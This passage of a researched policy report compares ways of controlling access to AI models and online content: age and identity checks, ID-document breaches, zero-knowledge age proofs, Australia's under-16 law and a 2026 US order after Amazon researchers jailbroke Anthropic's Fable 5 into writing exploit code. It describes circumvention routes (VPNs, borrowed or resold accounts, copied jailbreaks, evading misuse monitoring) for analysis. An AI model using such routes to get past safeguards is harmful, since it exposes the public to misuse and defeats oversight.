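Only one of the 154 sites detected and blocked the two VPN services the researchers tried. Two more checked every visitor's age, wherever the visitor seemed to be. So a visitor could avoid the age check on at least 66 of the 69 sites that had one for Britain by appearing to be in a country that doesn't require it. A site can prevent this by checking everybody, which burdens adults in countries with no such law, or by blocking VPNs, which shuts out people who use them for privacy.

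The researchers attacked the checks directly and got past all ten services that estimate age from a face and four of the eight that accept documents. This shows that the checks can be beaten, but the government study is a better guide to how many children beat them. It found that about 1.4% of all children had used altered images or a disguise to look older, or roughly one in 18 of those who had ever encountered a face check. Even if the true number is several times higher, most children who encounter a face check don't seem to get past it this way.

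### Borrowed, bought and resold accounts

A check on the user can work accurately and still let the wrong person in if someone else takes it. Ofcom describes parents and older siblings who complete a check for a child, lend their details or share an account that has already passed. Accurate facial age estimation doesn't prevent this, because the face it checks belongs to an adult.

Sites make such sharing easier when they check once and remember the result. Lavermicocca and colleagues tested accounts on 15 video sites, and 13 of them let two devices in different places play videos through one account at the same time. Ten other sites asked for proof of age at every visit, which largely prevents sharing but bothers honest adults. Lavermicocca and colleagues expect sellers to offer accounts that have already passed a check, though they did not measure how many do.

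For hosted AI models, resale is already a practical concern. In November 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) described a marked rise since September in attacks that used AI. As Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reported, the agency put the lower cost and greater speed largely down to hacking software "combined with cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". (An API is a programming interface, through which other software can use a model.)

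Turning to an open model is leakage, while buying access from a reseller is circumvention, because the buyer is using a hosted model under someone else's name. The agency gave no figures for either, so it isn't clear which matters more. It also said the attackers were exploiting familiar weaknesses, which a fairly ordinary model may be able to find.

Verifying customers' identities is much less useful when people resell access to their accounts. The company knows who opened the account but not who is using it, and if it bans the seller, the customer can buy access from someone else. A physical security key protects an account from thieves but does little to stop an owner who is willing to share it. But a reseller's account may be easier to notice because it combines suspicious requests from many customers, and closing it cuts all of them off. A strict identity check then helps mainly by making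 it harder for the reseller to open another account.

### The control points side by side

The table compares how the controls fail. Most of its entries are based on expert tests and single cases, because good surveys exist only for age checks.

| Control point | Skill needed | Cost | Can others reuse one success? | Can anyone repair the failure? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model with published weights | Experience of fine-tuning for the first person, little for those who download the result | Under $100 in computing for small models, plus suitable text if the model never learned the subject | Yes, as an altered copy | Only in the next model |
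| Company that runs a hosted model | From little to expert, depending on the company and the subject | From minutes to tens of hours of expert time | Yes, until the company notices | Yes, for every user at once |
| Intermediary | Little, beyond knowing where to look | Often minutes | Yes, as a link or saved copy | Partly, since each business can remove only what it handles |
| User, age check | Little | Often nothing | Anyone can use a VPN, but a borrowed document or account serves few people | Partly, with repeated checks or checks in every country |
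| User, identity check | Little for someone who buys access | The reseller's price | Yes, among the reseller's customers | Yes, one account at a time |

The skill column describes only the first person to succeed. If an expert spends 30 hours finding a jailbreak and a thousand people copy it, the effort averages less than two minutes per person. A hosted model's protection against the copiers depends on the provider fixing the weakness that the jailbreak exploits.

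Let *D* be the number of days between somebody publishing a way past a control and the company closing it, and *F* the number of days until somebody publishes the next one. The share of the time that the control stands open to people with no skill of their own is

*D* / (*D* + *F*).

With *D* = 3 days and *F* = 27 days, the control is open 10% of the time. If automated tools reduce *F* to 3 days, it is open half the time, and the company would have to close each gap in eight hours to get back to 10%. The formula assumes that everyone hears of a new method at once, but many people never hear of it. Some methods also never become public, so a company can't start fixing them.

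Nobody can recall the copies of a published model, so *D* has no end and the share approaches 100%, however hard the first success was. Tamper resistance therefore only delays the first altered copy.

### A bored teenager and a patient thief

A control can be good enough for one kind of user and useless against another. Millions of teenagers may face an age check, most of them with only a weak motive to get past it. The check helps every time one of them gives up, and those who get through do limited harm, mostly to themselves. A check that turned away 80% of them would be a success, even if any expert could get past it in a minute.

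An attacker who expects to steal a large sum will spend days trying to get past a control and will pay for help. Blocking 80% of attempts gives little protection if the attacker can keep trying. A control is useful if getting past it costs more than the crime is worth, or takes so long that somebody notices. Where a single success could be catastrophic, even stopping 99% of attackers may not be enough.

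Lavermicocca and colleagues anticipate the objection that age checks only need to discourage casual users. They reply that the checks collect sensitive data from adults across a whole population, and that protection which fails with little effort may not justify collecting it. It is fair to ask for that justification, but a specialist's success in getting past a check doesn't show how much protection it gives. The researchers judged some of their methods to be beyond most minors. Their results on VPNs are stronger evidence against the checks, because a child needs little technical knowledge to use a VPN.

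In the government study, 44% of children who had got round checks said that harder checks would stop them, 40% chose the risk of a permanent ban and 39% a message to their parents. Only 12% said that nothing would. People are poor at predicting their own behaviour, but these answers suggest that the children are casual users whom a moderate obstacle or a small risk might put off, unlike a thief with a stock of bought accounts, who has no reason to fear a ban.

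### Counting the people who get through

Better surveys could settle much of the question about teenagers. They would have to ask about each type of check separately, and count attempts and failures as well as successes. They could also make honesty safer. In one established method, each child tosses a coin in private, answers "yes" if it lands heads, and tells the truth if it lands tails. Nobody can tell what a particular "yes" means, but if a share *y* of the children say yes, the share who have really beaten a check is about

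2*y* − 1.

If 55% say yes, the estimate is 10%. With 2,299 children, the margin of error for this method would be about 4 percentage points either way, compared with about 1 point for a direct question, so the survey would need roughly eleven times as many children to be equally precise.

Websites' records can't replace such surveys because they show how many visitors start a check, pass it or leave, but not how many of those who passed were children or how many of those who left were adults. Device tracking like Ofcom's could supply those numbers if the software also detected all VPN use and borrowed accounts.

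Surveys won't find determined attackers, who are too rare and have good reason to lie. If none of 2,299 people surveyed had attacked a hosted model, the true share could still be as high as about 0.13%, or 130,000 people on a service with 100 million users.

A company could instead hire testers to behave like attackers on the live service, without telling the staff who watch for misuse. If the staff caught 30 of 50 testers, they would be catching about 60% of such attackers. If they also caught 120 real attackers over the same period, there were probably about 200 in all, of whom 80 got through. This estimate assumes that real attackers are as easy to catch as the testers. If real attackers are more careful, more than 80 got through. The company would also need to update the tests whenever an investigation found a method that its testers had not thought of.

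## What does each control cost in privacy?

Age and identity checks are harder to get past when they require more, such as a live selfie as well as a passport, or a fresh check at every visit, but everyone checked then gives up more privacy. Other controls range from collecting no data to scanning every conversation.

| Control | What it collects | From whom | Who holds it | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
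| Limits in the model's weights | Nothing | Nobody | Nobody | Not applicable |
| Classifiers and account monitoring | Conversations and account history | Every user of a hosted model | The company that runs the model | Often 30 days after the user deletes them, but years in some cases |
| Hubs, payment companies, search engines | Mostly records they already have, such as uploads, payments and searches | Their own customers | The intermediary | Depends on the business |
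| Age signal from a device | An age or birth date, of which apps receive only an age band | Whoever sets up the device | The maker of the operating system | Probably as long as the account exists |
| Facial age estimation | A selfie or short video | Everyone who wants to enter | The service, a contractor, or nobody if the phone does the work | From no time to about a month, by British services' accounts |
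| Document check | Name, birth date, address, document number, photograph | Everyone who wants to enter | Usually a contractor | From an hour to a year or more |

An age signal reveals little, while a document check ties a legal name to a particular activity.

### What AI companies keep of a conversation

A conversation with a chatbot can be more revealing than a passport. People ask about illnesses, debts and marriages, and a company that looks for misuse has to run software over all of it. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had these rules for consumer accounts at the end of 2025:

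| Company | Ordinary conversations | Conversations it may keep longer |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days | Those it needs for security or legal reasons |
| Anthropic | Until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days | Up to five years if the user allows training on them; up to two years if software flags a breach of the rules |
| Google (Gemini) | 18 months by default | Up to three years if a human reviewer has seen them, even if the user deletes them |

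Keeping flagged conversations longer helps investigators, but many of those conversations are innocent. In the earlier example of a rare danger, fewer than one in a hundred flagged requests was malicious. In that case, a company that kept everything its classifier flagged would mostly be storing innocent questions from people such as nurses, novelists and security testers.

OpenAI said in August 2025 that if its software detects someone planning to harm others, trained staff read the conversation and may report an imminent threat of serious physical harm to the police. At that time the company did not report users who seemed likely to harm only themselves, out of respect for their privacy. American law requires companies to report any apparent child sexual abuse material they find to a national clearinghouse, which passes reports to the police. OpenAI made 75,027 such reports in the first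 half of 2025, up from 947 a year earlier. More users and more uploaded images may explain part of that rise.

A shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026 showed how hard it is to decide when a company should report a user to the police. OpenAI had banned the attacker's account the previous June over violent content but had not told the police, because it saw no sign of an imminent attack. A lower threshold might have led OpenAI to alert them, but it would also send police to more people who were writing fiction or venting anger. Outsiders can't judge the right threshold without knowing how many reports turn out to be mistaken.

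A court can also override a company's promise to delete users' chats. In May 2025 an American judge ordered OpenAI to keep chats that users had deleted, because the New York Times was suing the company over copyright. That duty ended in September, but the court later told OpenAI to give the newspaper's lawyers 20 million chats, with identifying details removed, from people who had no part in the dispute.

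### Who went through 69 million age checks

Ofcom counted more than 69 million completed age checks on 32 services in Britain between July and December 2025, 23 times as many as in the previous six months. The national total is higher, because the count covers only those services and some of them had not yet reported their December figures. The count also leaves out age inference from users' behaviour.

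Most of these checks were presumably on adults. On average, 57.8% of the people who completed a check were assessed as over 18, or over the service's own higher threshold. The rest included some adults, since a service that sets its threshold at 25 will initially fail most 22-year-olds. But the share varied widely between services, and one person may have completed several checks, so nobody can calculate from these figures how many adults were checked.

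Services told Ofcom that they kept little personal data. One pornography site's contractor held face images and identity documents for up to an hour. A social media company generally kept data for 72 hours and never for more than 30 days. Another had cut its retention period for photographs from seven days to three. Two more services analysed faces entirely on the user's phone. These are the companies' own accounts, and Lavermicocca and colleagues point out that outsiders can rarely verify such promises.

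### How many people to check for each child protected

A fair test of an age check compares the people it burdens with the children it protects. Let *k* be the share of people checked who are children and would otherwise have got in. As in the removal formula, a share *b* of them get past the check, and a share *s* of those it stops go elsewhere. The number of people checked for each child protected is then

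1 / (*k* × (1 − *b*) × (1 − *s*)).

With *k* = 0.05, *b* = 0.2 and *s* = 0.5, a service checks 50 people for each child it protects. Whether that is too many depends on what it collects. People lose little privacy if the check uses selfies that never leave their phones. If the service collects passports instead, and thieves steal one in a hundred, the check exposes one passport for every two children it protects.

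The same calculation explains why AI companies ask security professionals, but not all users, for documents. In the earlier example of 1,000 people who wanted a working exploit, the check kept out 45 attackers, or one for every 22 people who identified themselves. Suppose instead that a company demanded a passport from every user of a general chatbot. If one user in 100,000 were an attacker and the demand stopped half of the attackers, the company would collect 200,000 passports for each attacker stopped, even if none of those attackers went elsewhere.

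Nobody knows the real ratio for either kind of check, because services don't record which visitors were children and AI companies don't know how many attackers there were to begin with. Researchers could estimate the ratio for children by tracking the same families for several months before and after a check begins and counting how many different adults went through it in that time.

### How identity documents leaked

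AU10TIX checked documents for Uber, TikTok and others. Techdirt's *Yet Another ID Verification Service Breached* (2024) reported that an AU10TIX administrator's login details had been available online for more than a year. Those details gave access to names, birth dates and images of identity documents. AU10TIX said it had found no evidence that anyone had exploited the data.

In July 2025, intruders copied about 72,000 images from Tea, an app where women warn one another about men they have dated. About 13,000 of these were selfies and identity photographs that members had sent to prove they were women. Tea had left them in an old storage system without adequate protection, although its privacy policy promised to delete the selfies after checking them.

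In 2025, intruders breached a contractor that handled customer support for the chat service Discord. Techdirt's *Another Day, Another Age Verification Data Breach* (2025) reported that they had gained access to images of identity documents, which some users had sent in to dispute the company's decision about their age. About 70,000 people may have had a document exposed. The Age Verification Providers Association (AVPA), a trade body, told Ofcom that the contractor's system was not designed for such sensitive data. Estimating age from a face spares most people from showing a document, but the people it misjudges may have to send one to a support desk.

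The largest known case became public on 1 September 2026, when KrebsOnSecurity (2026) reported that a criminal website was selling scans of more than 153 million American and Canadian driving licences. The site's owners said they had been copying data from an identity-checking company for over a year. The reporter, Brian Krebs, found his own licence there, timestamped on a day in June 2025 when he had rented a car. He and others traced the scans to IDScan, which checks documents for car-rental companies, shops and cannabis dispensaries.

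IDScan later confirmed a breach but gave much lower figures. *IDScan confirms hackers stole millions of driver's licenses during data breach* (Whittaker, 2026) reports that, in a filing to the state of Illinois, the company said intruders had access from 1 April to 2 September 2026 and 13 to 15 million people were affected. If both totals were right, the thieves would have had 10 to 12 scans of the average person, which seems high for people renting cars. IDScan's estimate is preliminary, and the company has not seen the full set of stolen data. The dates also conflict, unless IDScan still had Krebs's scan nine months after he rented the car.

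IDScan has not published the cause. It said afterwards that it had restricted or shut down some of the programming interfaces clients use to reach its system, which may hint at the cause. Smalley (2026) reported in *Canadian regulator opens probe of IDScan for allegedly violating data privacy laws* that Canada's privacy commissioner is investigating the company's security and whether it notified victims adequately. IDScan's first public notice included an instruction that kept search engines from listing it.

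IDScan does most of its business at shop counters, and Kolas (2026) notes in *Age Verification is an AI Cybersecurity Problem* that nobody has tied the breach to online age laws. The breach is still relevant because online checks require the same documents. A stolen licence can help a criminal open a bank account, and might help one pass an AI company's identity check under somebody else's name. It can also reveal the address of a person hiding from a violent partner. Victims cannot change their faces after a theft the way they would change a password.

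### What deletion can and can't prevent

The number of documents a thief can find at any moment is roughly the rate at which a company receives them multiplied by how long it keeps them. IDScan says it performs more than 21 million checks a month. If every check left a scan, the company would hold about 250 million scans if it kept each one for a year, 4.9 million if it kept each one for a week, and about 29,000 if it kept each one for an hour.

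Deleting document scans quickly gives less protection against intruders who stay in a company's servers than against those who get in briefly. Someone with continuous access for five months could copy each of roughly 105 million scans as it arrived, even if the company deleted every one within the hour. Only a check that keeps the document on the user's own phone avoids both risks.

Most American age-check laws forbid keeping users' personal information afterwards. Liu and Scheffler (2026), in *Adequately Tailoring Age Verification Regulations*, reviewed the laws of 25 states that require websites with sexual material to check ages. Eighteen forbid keeping personal information after the check, and five forbid keeping it at any time. Virginia's law has no privacy requirement. Tennessee's requires "anonymized" records to be kept for at least seven years, and researchers or thieves might be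 able to identify people by combining those records with other data.

A ban on retention works only if companies follow it, and storing scans seems to be common in the wider identity-checking business. Smalley (2026), in *Lawmakers warn ID verification companies to bolster security after September hack*, reported in November that Krebs had found more than two dozen companies that keep scans, often by default, and that their business customers often have to pay extra to stop it. Before that report, six members of Congress from both parties had written to several such companies to ask how they protect the data.

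Liu and Scheffler also compare document uploads, face estimation and digital credentials. They largely agree with Lueks and colleagues on accuracy and privacy, but they also consider convenience. Face estimation is probably the easiest for users, while credentials require a suitable phone and are harder for websites to adopt.

The privacy of an age check depends partly on where it runs. A remote server can test for forgery better than a phone can, but the user then has to send it the document or selfie. Tennessee's law requires a check that matches the user's face to their identity document and expires after an hour. This makes it harder for a child to borrow an adult's login, but adults have to send the same sensitive data repeatedly.

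### Proving an age without showing it

A zero-knowledge proof offers a way to satisfy a website without giving it a document. The European Union has built an age-checking app around this idea. Its first design appeared in July 2025, and the European Commission lists Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Spain as countries adapting it. Using it involves five steps:

1. The user proves their age once, during setup. They can scan a passport and record a video selfie, which the app compares on the phone. Biometric Update reports that they can also use an identity card or a banking app, or go to a service counter.
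2. An issuer sends the phone a small file stating that its holder is over 18. The file carries a digital signature, a number that only the issuer can produce but that anyone can check.
3. A website with an age limit asks for proof and sends a fresh random number, so that nobody can reuse an old answer.
4. The phone calculates a proof that it holds a file with a valid signature and that the file says "over 18". The proof contains neither the file nor the signature.
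5. The website checks the proof against the issuer's public key and lets the user in.

The signature has to stay hidden because it is unique. If websites saw it, two of them could compare records and discover that they had the same visitor, and the issuer could look up that visitor's name.

A much simpler scheme, published by the cryptographer Claus Schnorr in 1989, lets someone prove they know a secret number without revealing it. Suppose the secret is 7. Its owner publishes 13, the remainder when 2⁷ is divided by 23. Anyone could work backwards from 13 to 7, but nobody knows a practical way to do this when the numbers are hundreds of digits long.

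To prove they know the secret, the owner picks a random number, say 4, and sends 16, the remainder when 2⁴ is divided by 23. The checker replies with a random challenge, say 3. The owner calculates 4 + 3 × 7 = 25, divides by 11 because the remainders of the powers of 2 repeat every 11 steps, and sends the remainder, 3. The checker then confirms that 2³ and 16 × 13³ both leave a remainder of 8 when divided by 23.

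The answer doesn't reveal the secret, because the checker never sees the random 4 added to it. Someone without the secret could prepare an answer to only one of the 11 possible challenges, and would usually fail. The EU's app proves a more complicated statement, about a signature and an age, but relies on the same principle.

### Where a name can still get out

The Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, called the app "completely anonymous" and said users could not be traced, according to heise online's *EU ID App for Minors*. AVPA says only that the proof sits on the user's device and involves no central database. AVPA's statement fairly describes what a website receives, but von der Leyen's claim is too strong for the whole process.

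The issuer has to establish the user's age, so it may see an identity document and know who has the app. The EU's design also recommends that the issuer provide the app. EDRi, a European network of digital-rights groups, objects in *Why the EU age-verification tool does not solve privacy concerns* that a single organisation would then control both the issuing of proofs and their use.

At first, not every phone could produce a zero-knowledge proof. In April 2026 iPhone users were to receive a batch of signed files, each to be used once. Each visit shows a different signature, so websites can't match two visits. But an issuer that kept a list of its signatures could still identify a visitor with the website's help. EDRi also criticised the design for leaving zero-knowledge proofs optional. A revision in August 2026 made them the required method, though the app can still fall back on showing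 the signed file.

Even a perfect proof of age can't hide the other data a website receives, such as the visitor's internet address, browser details and sometimes an account name or card number. A dishonest website could also pretend that the proof had failed and ask for a passport instead. EFF therefore wants both better cryptography and rules against excessive demands for verification.

The app itself may have flaws too. Kolas cites a security consultant, Paul Moore, who claimed to have hacked a public version in under two minutes. Strong anonymity also makes sharing harder to detect, because a website that can't tell whether two proofs came from the same person can't easily notice that one adult is supplying proofs to a hundred children.

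France requires pornography sites to offer at least one method with "double anonymity", in which the company that checks a visitor's identity doesn't learn which site they are visiting, and the site receives only a statement of age. Lavermicocca and colleagues compared five European sets of rules and found that only the French and Italian ones explicitly require this. The protection fails if the company and the site share their records. Lavermicocca and colleagues cite investigations that found a checking company under the same corporate control as pornography sites, and "privacy-first" providers whose software contained advertising trackers.

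### People who are refused or stay away

Some adults can't complete an age check, however well it protects their data. EFF worries that the EU's app will exclude refugees, homeless people and others without official documents, according to Creatives Unite's *The Commission Releases The Second Version of The Digital Age Verification Blueprint*. Liu and Scheffler also list people without modern phones and people with facial paralysis or other conditions that make face estimation less reliable. Offering several methods helps, but someone with neither a document nor a suitable phone may be left with only the face scan.

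An adult who is wrongly refused may also have no way to appeal. Many of the services Ofcom examined had no appeal process, and some only let users retry the same method. Only six could say how many appeals had succeeded, so the companies often don't know how many adults they turn away by mistake.

Other adults stay away by choice. In a survey by the Lucy Faithfull Foundation, a British child-protection charity, 47% of adults said they had watched less pornography since the age checks began. Some may have been glad to cut down, but among people who told Ofcom they had given it up because of concerns about proving their age, 75% worried that the checker would not protect their information. Lawyers call it a chilling effect when a rule deters people from lawful speech or reading. The effect could be worse for a chatbot, since people may want to ask it about an illness or an abusive partner without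 giving their name.

Lueks and colleagues explain that German law requires digital services to allow anonymous or pseudonymous use where this is technically feasible and reasonable. A law that makes people open age-checked accounts to read public pages may conflict with that duty. EU data-protection law also creates a circular problem, because an age-checking company may need a parent's consent to handle a child's data but can't know that the user is a child until it has checked.

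In a joint statement in 2026, security and privacy scientists argued that age checks remain difficult to deploy safely at scale. According to a summary by Lavermicocca and colleagues, they warned that people could bypass the checks, lose privacy or be excluded, and that governments or companies could later use the systems for other purposes. The risk of other uses grows with the amount of identity data a system keeps. A government that requires proof of age for pornography could extend the requirement to political forums with little new technology, and investigators could seek any records that link names to sites. A system that stores no such records would still make it easier to extend the requirement, but would leave investigators little to find.

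British regulators say that child safety doesn't have to come at the expense of privacy. Ofcom and the Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data-protection law, say that services must comply with both online-safety and data-protection rules, and that a method must be necessary and proportionate to the risk. They don't expect a service to use a method whose dangers outweigh its benefits. The standard is sensible, but a service can't apply it with much confidence while nobody knows how many children each check protects.

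## Who can be made to comply?

A rule on privacy, filters, age checks or model releases protects nobody if companies ignore it. Enforcement depends on how many parties must obey the rule, whether authorities can find them, whether a court can compel them, and whether outsiders can detect violations.

| Who has to obey | How many | Can an authority find them? | Can a court reach them? | Can outsiders see a failure? |
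|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers of leading models | Dozens at most | Yes | If they have offices or sales in the country | Partly, since anyone can test published weights but few people see the training data |
| Companies that run hosted models | A few large ones and many small ones | The large ones, easily | The large ones, usually | Partly, since tests can reveal a weak filter but not poor account monitoring |
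| App stores and card networks | A handful | Yes | Usually | Often, since a banned app is there for anyone to see |
| Websites that check ages | Thousands | Sometimes only by web address | Often not, if they are abroad | Yes, by visiting |
| Users | Millions | Only by investigating | If they are in the country | Rarely |

App stores and card networks are the easiest to make comply, but a company that is easy to compel may still be the wrong one to hold responsible. Kraakman's conditions for gatekeepers imply that it must also be able to prevent the misconduct. Even large companies can fail to comply, as Australia found when it tried to keep children off ten big platforms.

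### Australia's under-16 law

Since 10 December 2025, Australian law has required certain social media companies to take reasonable steps to stop children under 16 from having accounts. Children and parents face no penalty. The regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, believes the law covers ten platforms, including Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube. The Commissioner cannot formally declare this, so a company that disagrees can leave the question to a court.

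eSafety's *Social Media Minimum Age* (2026) reports that the platforms had removed or restricted about 4.7 million accounts by mid-December and blocked more than 300,000 others by early March. But these figures count accounts, and one child may have several, including some they no longer use.

Surveys of the children give a better idea of what changed. For eSafety's *Early days, early insights* (2026), researchers surveyed 4,121 children aged 10 to 16, and a parent of each, shortly before the law took effect. They went back to about a quarter of these families in March and April 2026 and compared the two sets of answers from the 803 children who were still under 16:

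| | Had an account, before | Had an account, after | Used it, before | Used it, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube | 33.2% | 23.3% | 78.0% | 73.6% |
| TikTok | 28.2% | 21.7% | 35.8% | 34.6% |
| Snapchat | 28.6% | 23.3% | 31.5% | 27.9% |
| Instagram | 21.6% | 19.3% | 26.4% | 25.5% |
| Any of the ten platforms | 52.4% | 42.1% | 85.9% | 81.5% |

The small fall in use suggests that the law has changed children's habits less than the number of deleted accounts implies. It doesn't by itself show that companies broke the law, because the law is about accounts and anyone can watch YouTube without one. About 37% of the children had an account both times, 13% lost theirs and 5% gained one, so roughly seven in ten of those who started with an account still had at least one.

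The study has no comparison group, because the law applies to the whole country. The children were also a few months older the second time, and older children are more likely to have accounts, so the law may have had a slightly larger effect than the figures show. Some activity may have moved to other services. The share of children using messaging services at least daily rose from 40.5% to 52.3%, and more children used Pinterest, which eSafety doesn't count among the restricted platforms. Their use of AI chatbots did not change significantly.

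### Why so many accounts survived

eSafety asked the children who still had accounts how they had kept them. They could give several reasons:

| Reason | Share of children who still had an account |
|---|---|
| The platform had not yet asked them to confirm their age | 50.2% |
| The account gave their age as 16 or over | 37.1% |
| The platform's check got their age wrong | 18.2% |
| They used another trick, such as make-up or someone else's ID | 12.0% |
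| A parent helped them get round the limit | 10.9% |
| They opened a new account after losing one | 8.5% |
| They used a VPN | 7.4% |
| A parent reported the account but the platform left it open | 4.1% |
| They appealed and got the account back | 2.5% |

A child whose age is never checked has nothing to evade. False ages are harder to classify because the child did lie, but possibly years earlier, to get past the platform's old minimum age. These lies kept working because companies still accepted the ages users gave, although eSafety had told them not to rely on those alone. The most common reasons therefore point to weak compliance by platforms more than evasion by children. In *Australia's Age Ban, Three Months In*, Stanford's Tech Impact and Policy Center also interprets the 50.2% as a figure about platforms, not children. The center's Social Media Lab helped design the study.

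However, a platform can estimate a user's age from their behaviour without asking them anything, so it may have checked some of these children and wrongly classed them as 16 or over. The platform would still have failed, but because its check was inaccurate rather than because it made no effort. Children may also prefer to blame the company, but in an earlier eSafety survey of 898 parents, 66.8% of those whose child had kept an account also said the platform had not yet asked for proof of age.

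Few children needed a VPN, as eSafety acknowledges, so the low figure doesn't show that they can't use one. More may try once the platforms start checking everybody.

eSafety also found that some platforms had made their own checks easier to pass. At least one invited users who had already said they were under 16 to take an age check in case they had entered the wrong age. It was predictable that many 14- and 15-year-olds would try a face scan, which is least reliable near the age limit. Some platforms allowed ten or more attempts at the same check, when good practice is no more than five. Some asked a parent who reported a child's account to prove the relationship, for instance with a lawyer's letter. Others hadn't used the age signals that app stores already offered, although some of them had argued for years that app stores should do more of the checking.

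### From a failure to a fine

The regulator, eSafety, can't win a case just by proving that children still have accounts. It says a court would consider which steps each company could have taken, how well they would have worked, what they would have cost and which ones the company took. This is fair to a company that did its best with imperfect technology, but it means eSafety needs internal evidence about each platform. By March it had sent the ten platforms 23 legally binding requests for information and opened investigations into five of them. It hoped to decide on enforcement by mid-2026.

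The government then gave the regulator more power. In June it introduced a bill to double the maximum fine from A$49.5 million and let the regulator demand board minutes and internal emails (Stanciuc, 2026, *Australia moves to double Big Tech fines and arm its regulator*). By October the maximum was A$109.2 million (about US$76 million), and the regulator could also question current and former staff, according to the Chinese news site Ifeng.

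Nobody had paid a fine under the law by then. In an interview published on 20 October, the communications minister, Anika Wells, said she expected the regulator to take Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, Snapchat and YouTube to court, but it had not yet filed a case (Stanciuc, 2026, *Australia set to sue Meta, TikTok, Snap and YouTube, Bloomberg reports*). The companies say they are complying, and Meta says it has removed more than 750,000 accounts it judged to belong to children under 16. On 22 October, *Meta Sued in Australia Over Alleged Harm to Children* (de Guzman, 2026) reported a private class action against Meta. A private suit can add pressure, but it doesn't establish whether Meta took the reasonable steps the law requires.

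A company that cares only about money will obey if

*q* × *F* > *G*,

where *q* is the chance of a fine, *F* is its size and *G* is what the company gains by not complying. If the chance is 10%, a fine of A$49.5 million costs the company an expected A$5 million, and one of A$109.2 million costs A$10.9 million. Raising the chance from 10% to 20% would double the expected cost again. The power to read a company's emails may therefore matter as much as the larger fine, since it makes it easier to prove what the company knew and which options it rejected.

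### Eighteen days without Fable 5

The Australian platforms could have asked their users' ages but often didn't. In June 2026, by contrast, the American government gave Anthropic a rule about its users that the company had no way to follow. Anthropic had released two versions of one model on 9 June. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went to a small group of trusted partners. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that researchers at Amazon then got past Fable 5's safeguards and had it identify several software flaws and write code showing how to exploit one of them.

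On 12 June the government ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using either version. The order took effect immediately and covered foreigners inside the United States as well as abroad, including Anthropic's own foreign staff. Anthropic couldn't reliably tell which users were American, so it cut off everyone.

The identity checks that AI companies use for cybersecurity work wouldn't have solved the problem in an afternoon. An American driving licence usually gives a name, an address and a date of birth, but not a nationality. Many people use a model through their employer's software, so Anthropic may know the employer but not the employee. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's guide, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, warned businesses that they might have to find every internal tool that sent requests to the two models and work out which foreign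 employees could use it.

On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a set of American organisations. It lifted the controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, and Fable 5 returned to the public the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that it says blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time, but refuses harmless programming requests more often. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to new models and their safeguards, prompt reports of serious jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research.

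Keeping foreigners off the models probably would not have prevented much misuse. Anthropic reports that every model it tested, including its own older models and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could produce the same demonstration as Fable 5. *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (2026) argues that the government's reversal showed how hard such an order is to sustain while similar abilities are available elsewhere. That partly explains the reversal, but the government also got a new safeguard and several promises before it backed down.

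The order worked much faster than Australia's law as a way to pressure a single company, but it gave the company less due process. According to CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order*, the government cited national security but gave the company no specific details of its concern. Anthropic complied but disputed that a narrow jailbreak justified withdrawing a commercial product.

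A provider can follow a rule that restricts some users only if it can tell which users those are. Otherwise it has to break the rule or shut out everyone. A list of approved customers is easier to follow, because the provider can start with nobody and add each organisation after checking it. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Mythos 5 returned this way and that the government also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. But everyone else has to wait, even if they want the model for harmless reasons.

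### Is using a hosted model an export?

The order also rested on a disputed reading of export law. Greenberg Traurig describes the order as the first known use of American export controls on a particular frontier model. These controls normally apply when goods, software or technical information leave the country. They can also apply within the United States, because American law treats releasing controlled technology to a foreign national as a "deemed export". If a model's answer reveals controlled technical information to a foreign engineer in Texas, the government could argue that an export has taken place.

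On the other side, a person who uses a hosted model receives its answers but not the model, which is the purpose of what Shevlane calls structured access. The Commerce Department itself has advised since 2009 that a company doesn't export anything merely by letting foreigners use its computing power online. On that view, an answer containing controlled information might be an export, but a recipe or a harmless piece of code would not be, and the order didn't distinguish between the two kinds of answer.

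The government lifted the order without settling whether access counts as an export. If it does, officials can restrict a hosted model overnight with powers they already have. If it doesn't, they need a new law from Congress, which would take longer but could set out what evidence officials need and how a company can appeal.

### Export controls on published weights

The June order, whatever its legal basis, could be directed at a single company. Once a model's weights are published, no operator can cut off access to them. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can still work, but only at chokepoints where someone still has something to withhold. There are a few such chokepoints between training and use.

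The most obvious time to impose controls on an open-weight model is before publication, when the developer still has the only copy. American rules have mostly not restricted publication. *The Open-Weight Paradox* recounts that a January 2025 rule covered the weights of certain closed models but exempted published ones, and that the Trump administration withdrew the rule that May. Requiring a licence to publish could also conflict with the First Amendment's protection of free speech. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights are speech, but wants any licensing system to include First Amendment protections either way. An American licensing requirement also would not bind a Chinese developer.

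A government can also withhold the chips developers use to train models. The evidence that this works is mixed. The United States put Z.AI, then known as Zhipu, on its trade blacklist in January 2025, and the company published the weights of GLM-5.3 nineteen months later. The restrictions may have weakened or delayed the model, but they did not prevent it.

Businesses that host models are a more practical target once a model's weights are public, because the largest models are too big to run on most people's computers. In September 2026, an article in Lawfare described pressure in Washington to make companies liable for hosting Chinese models, and quoted the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, as saying that sanctions were "on the table". Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other companies and organisations signed a letter against broad restrictions on open models. Hosting rules could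 affect a fraudster who rents an American server, but not one who uses a foreign host or runs a small model on a laptop.

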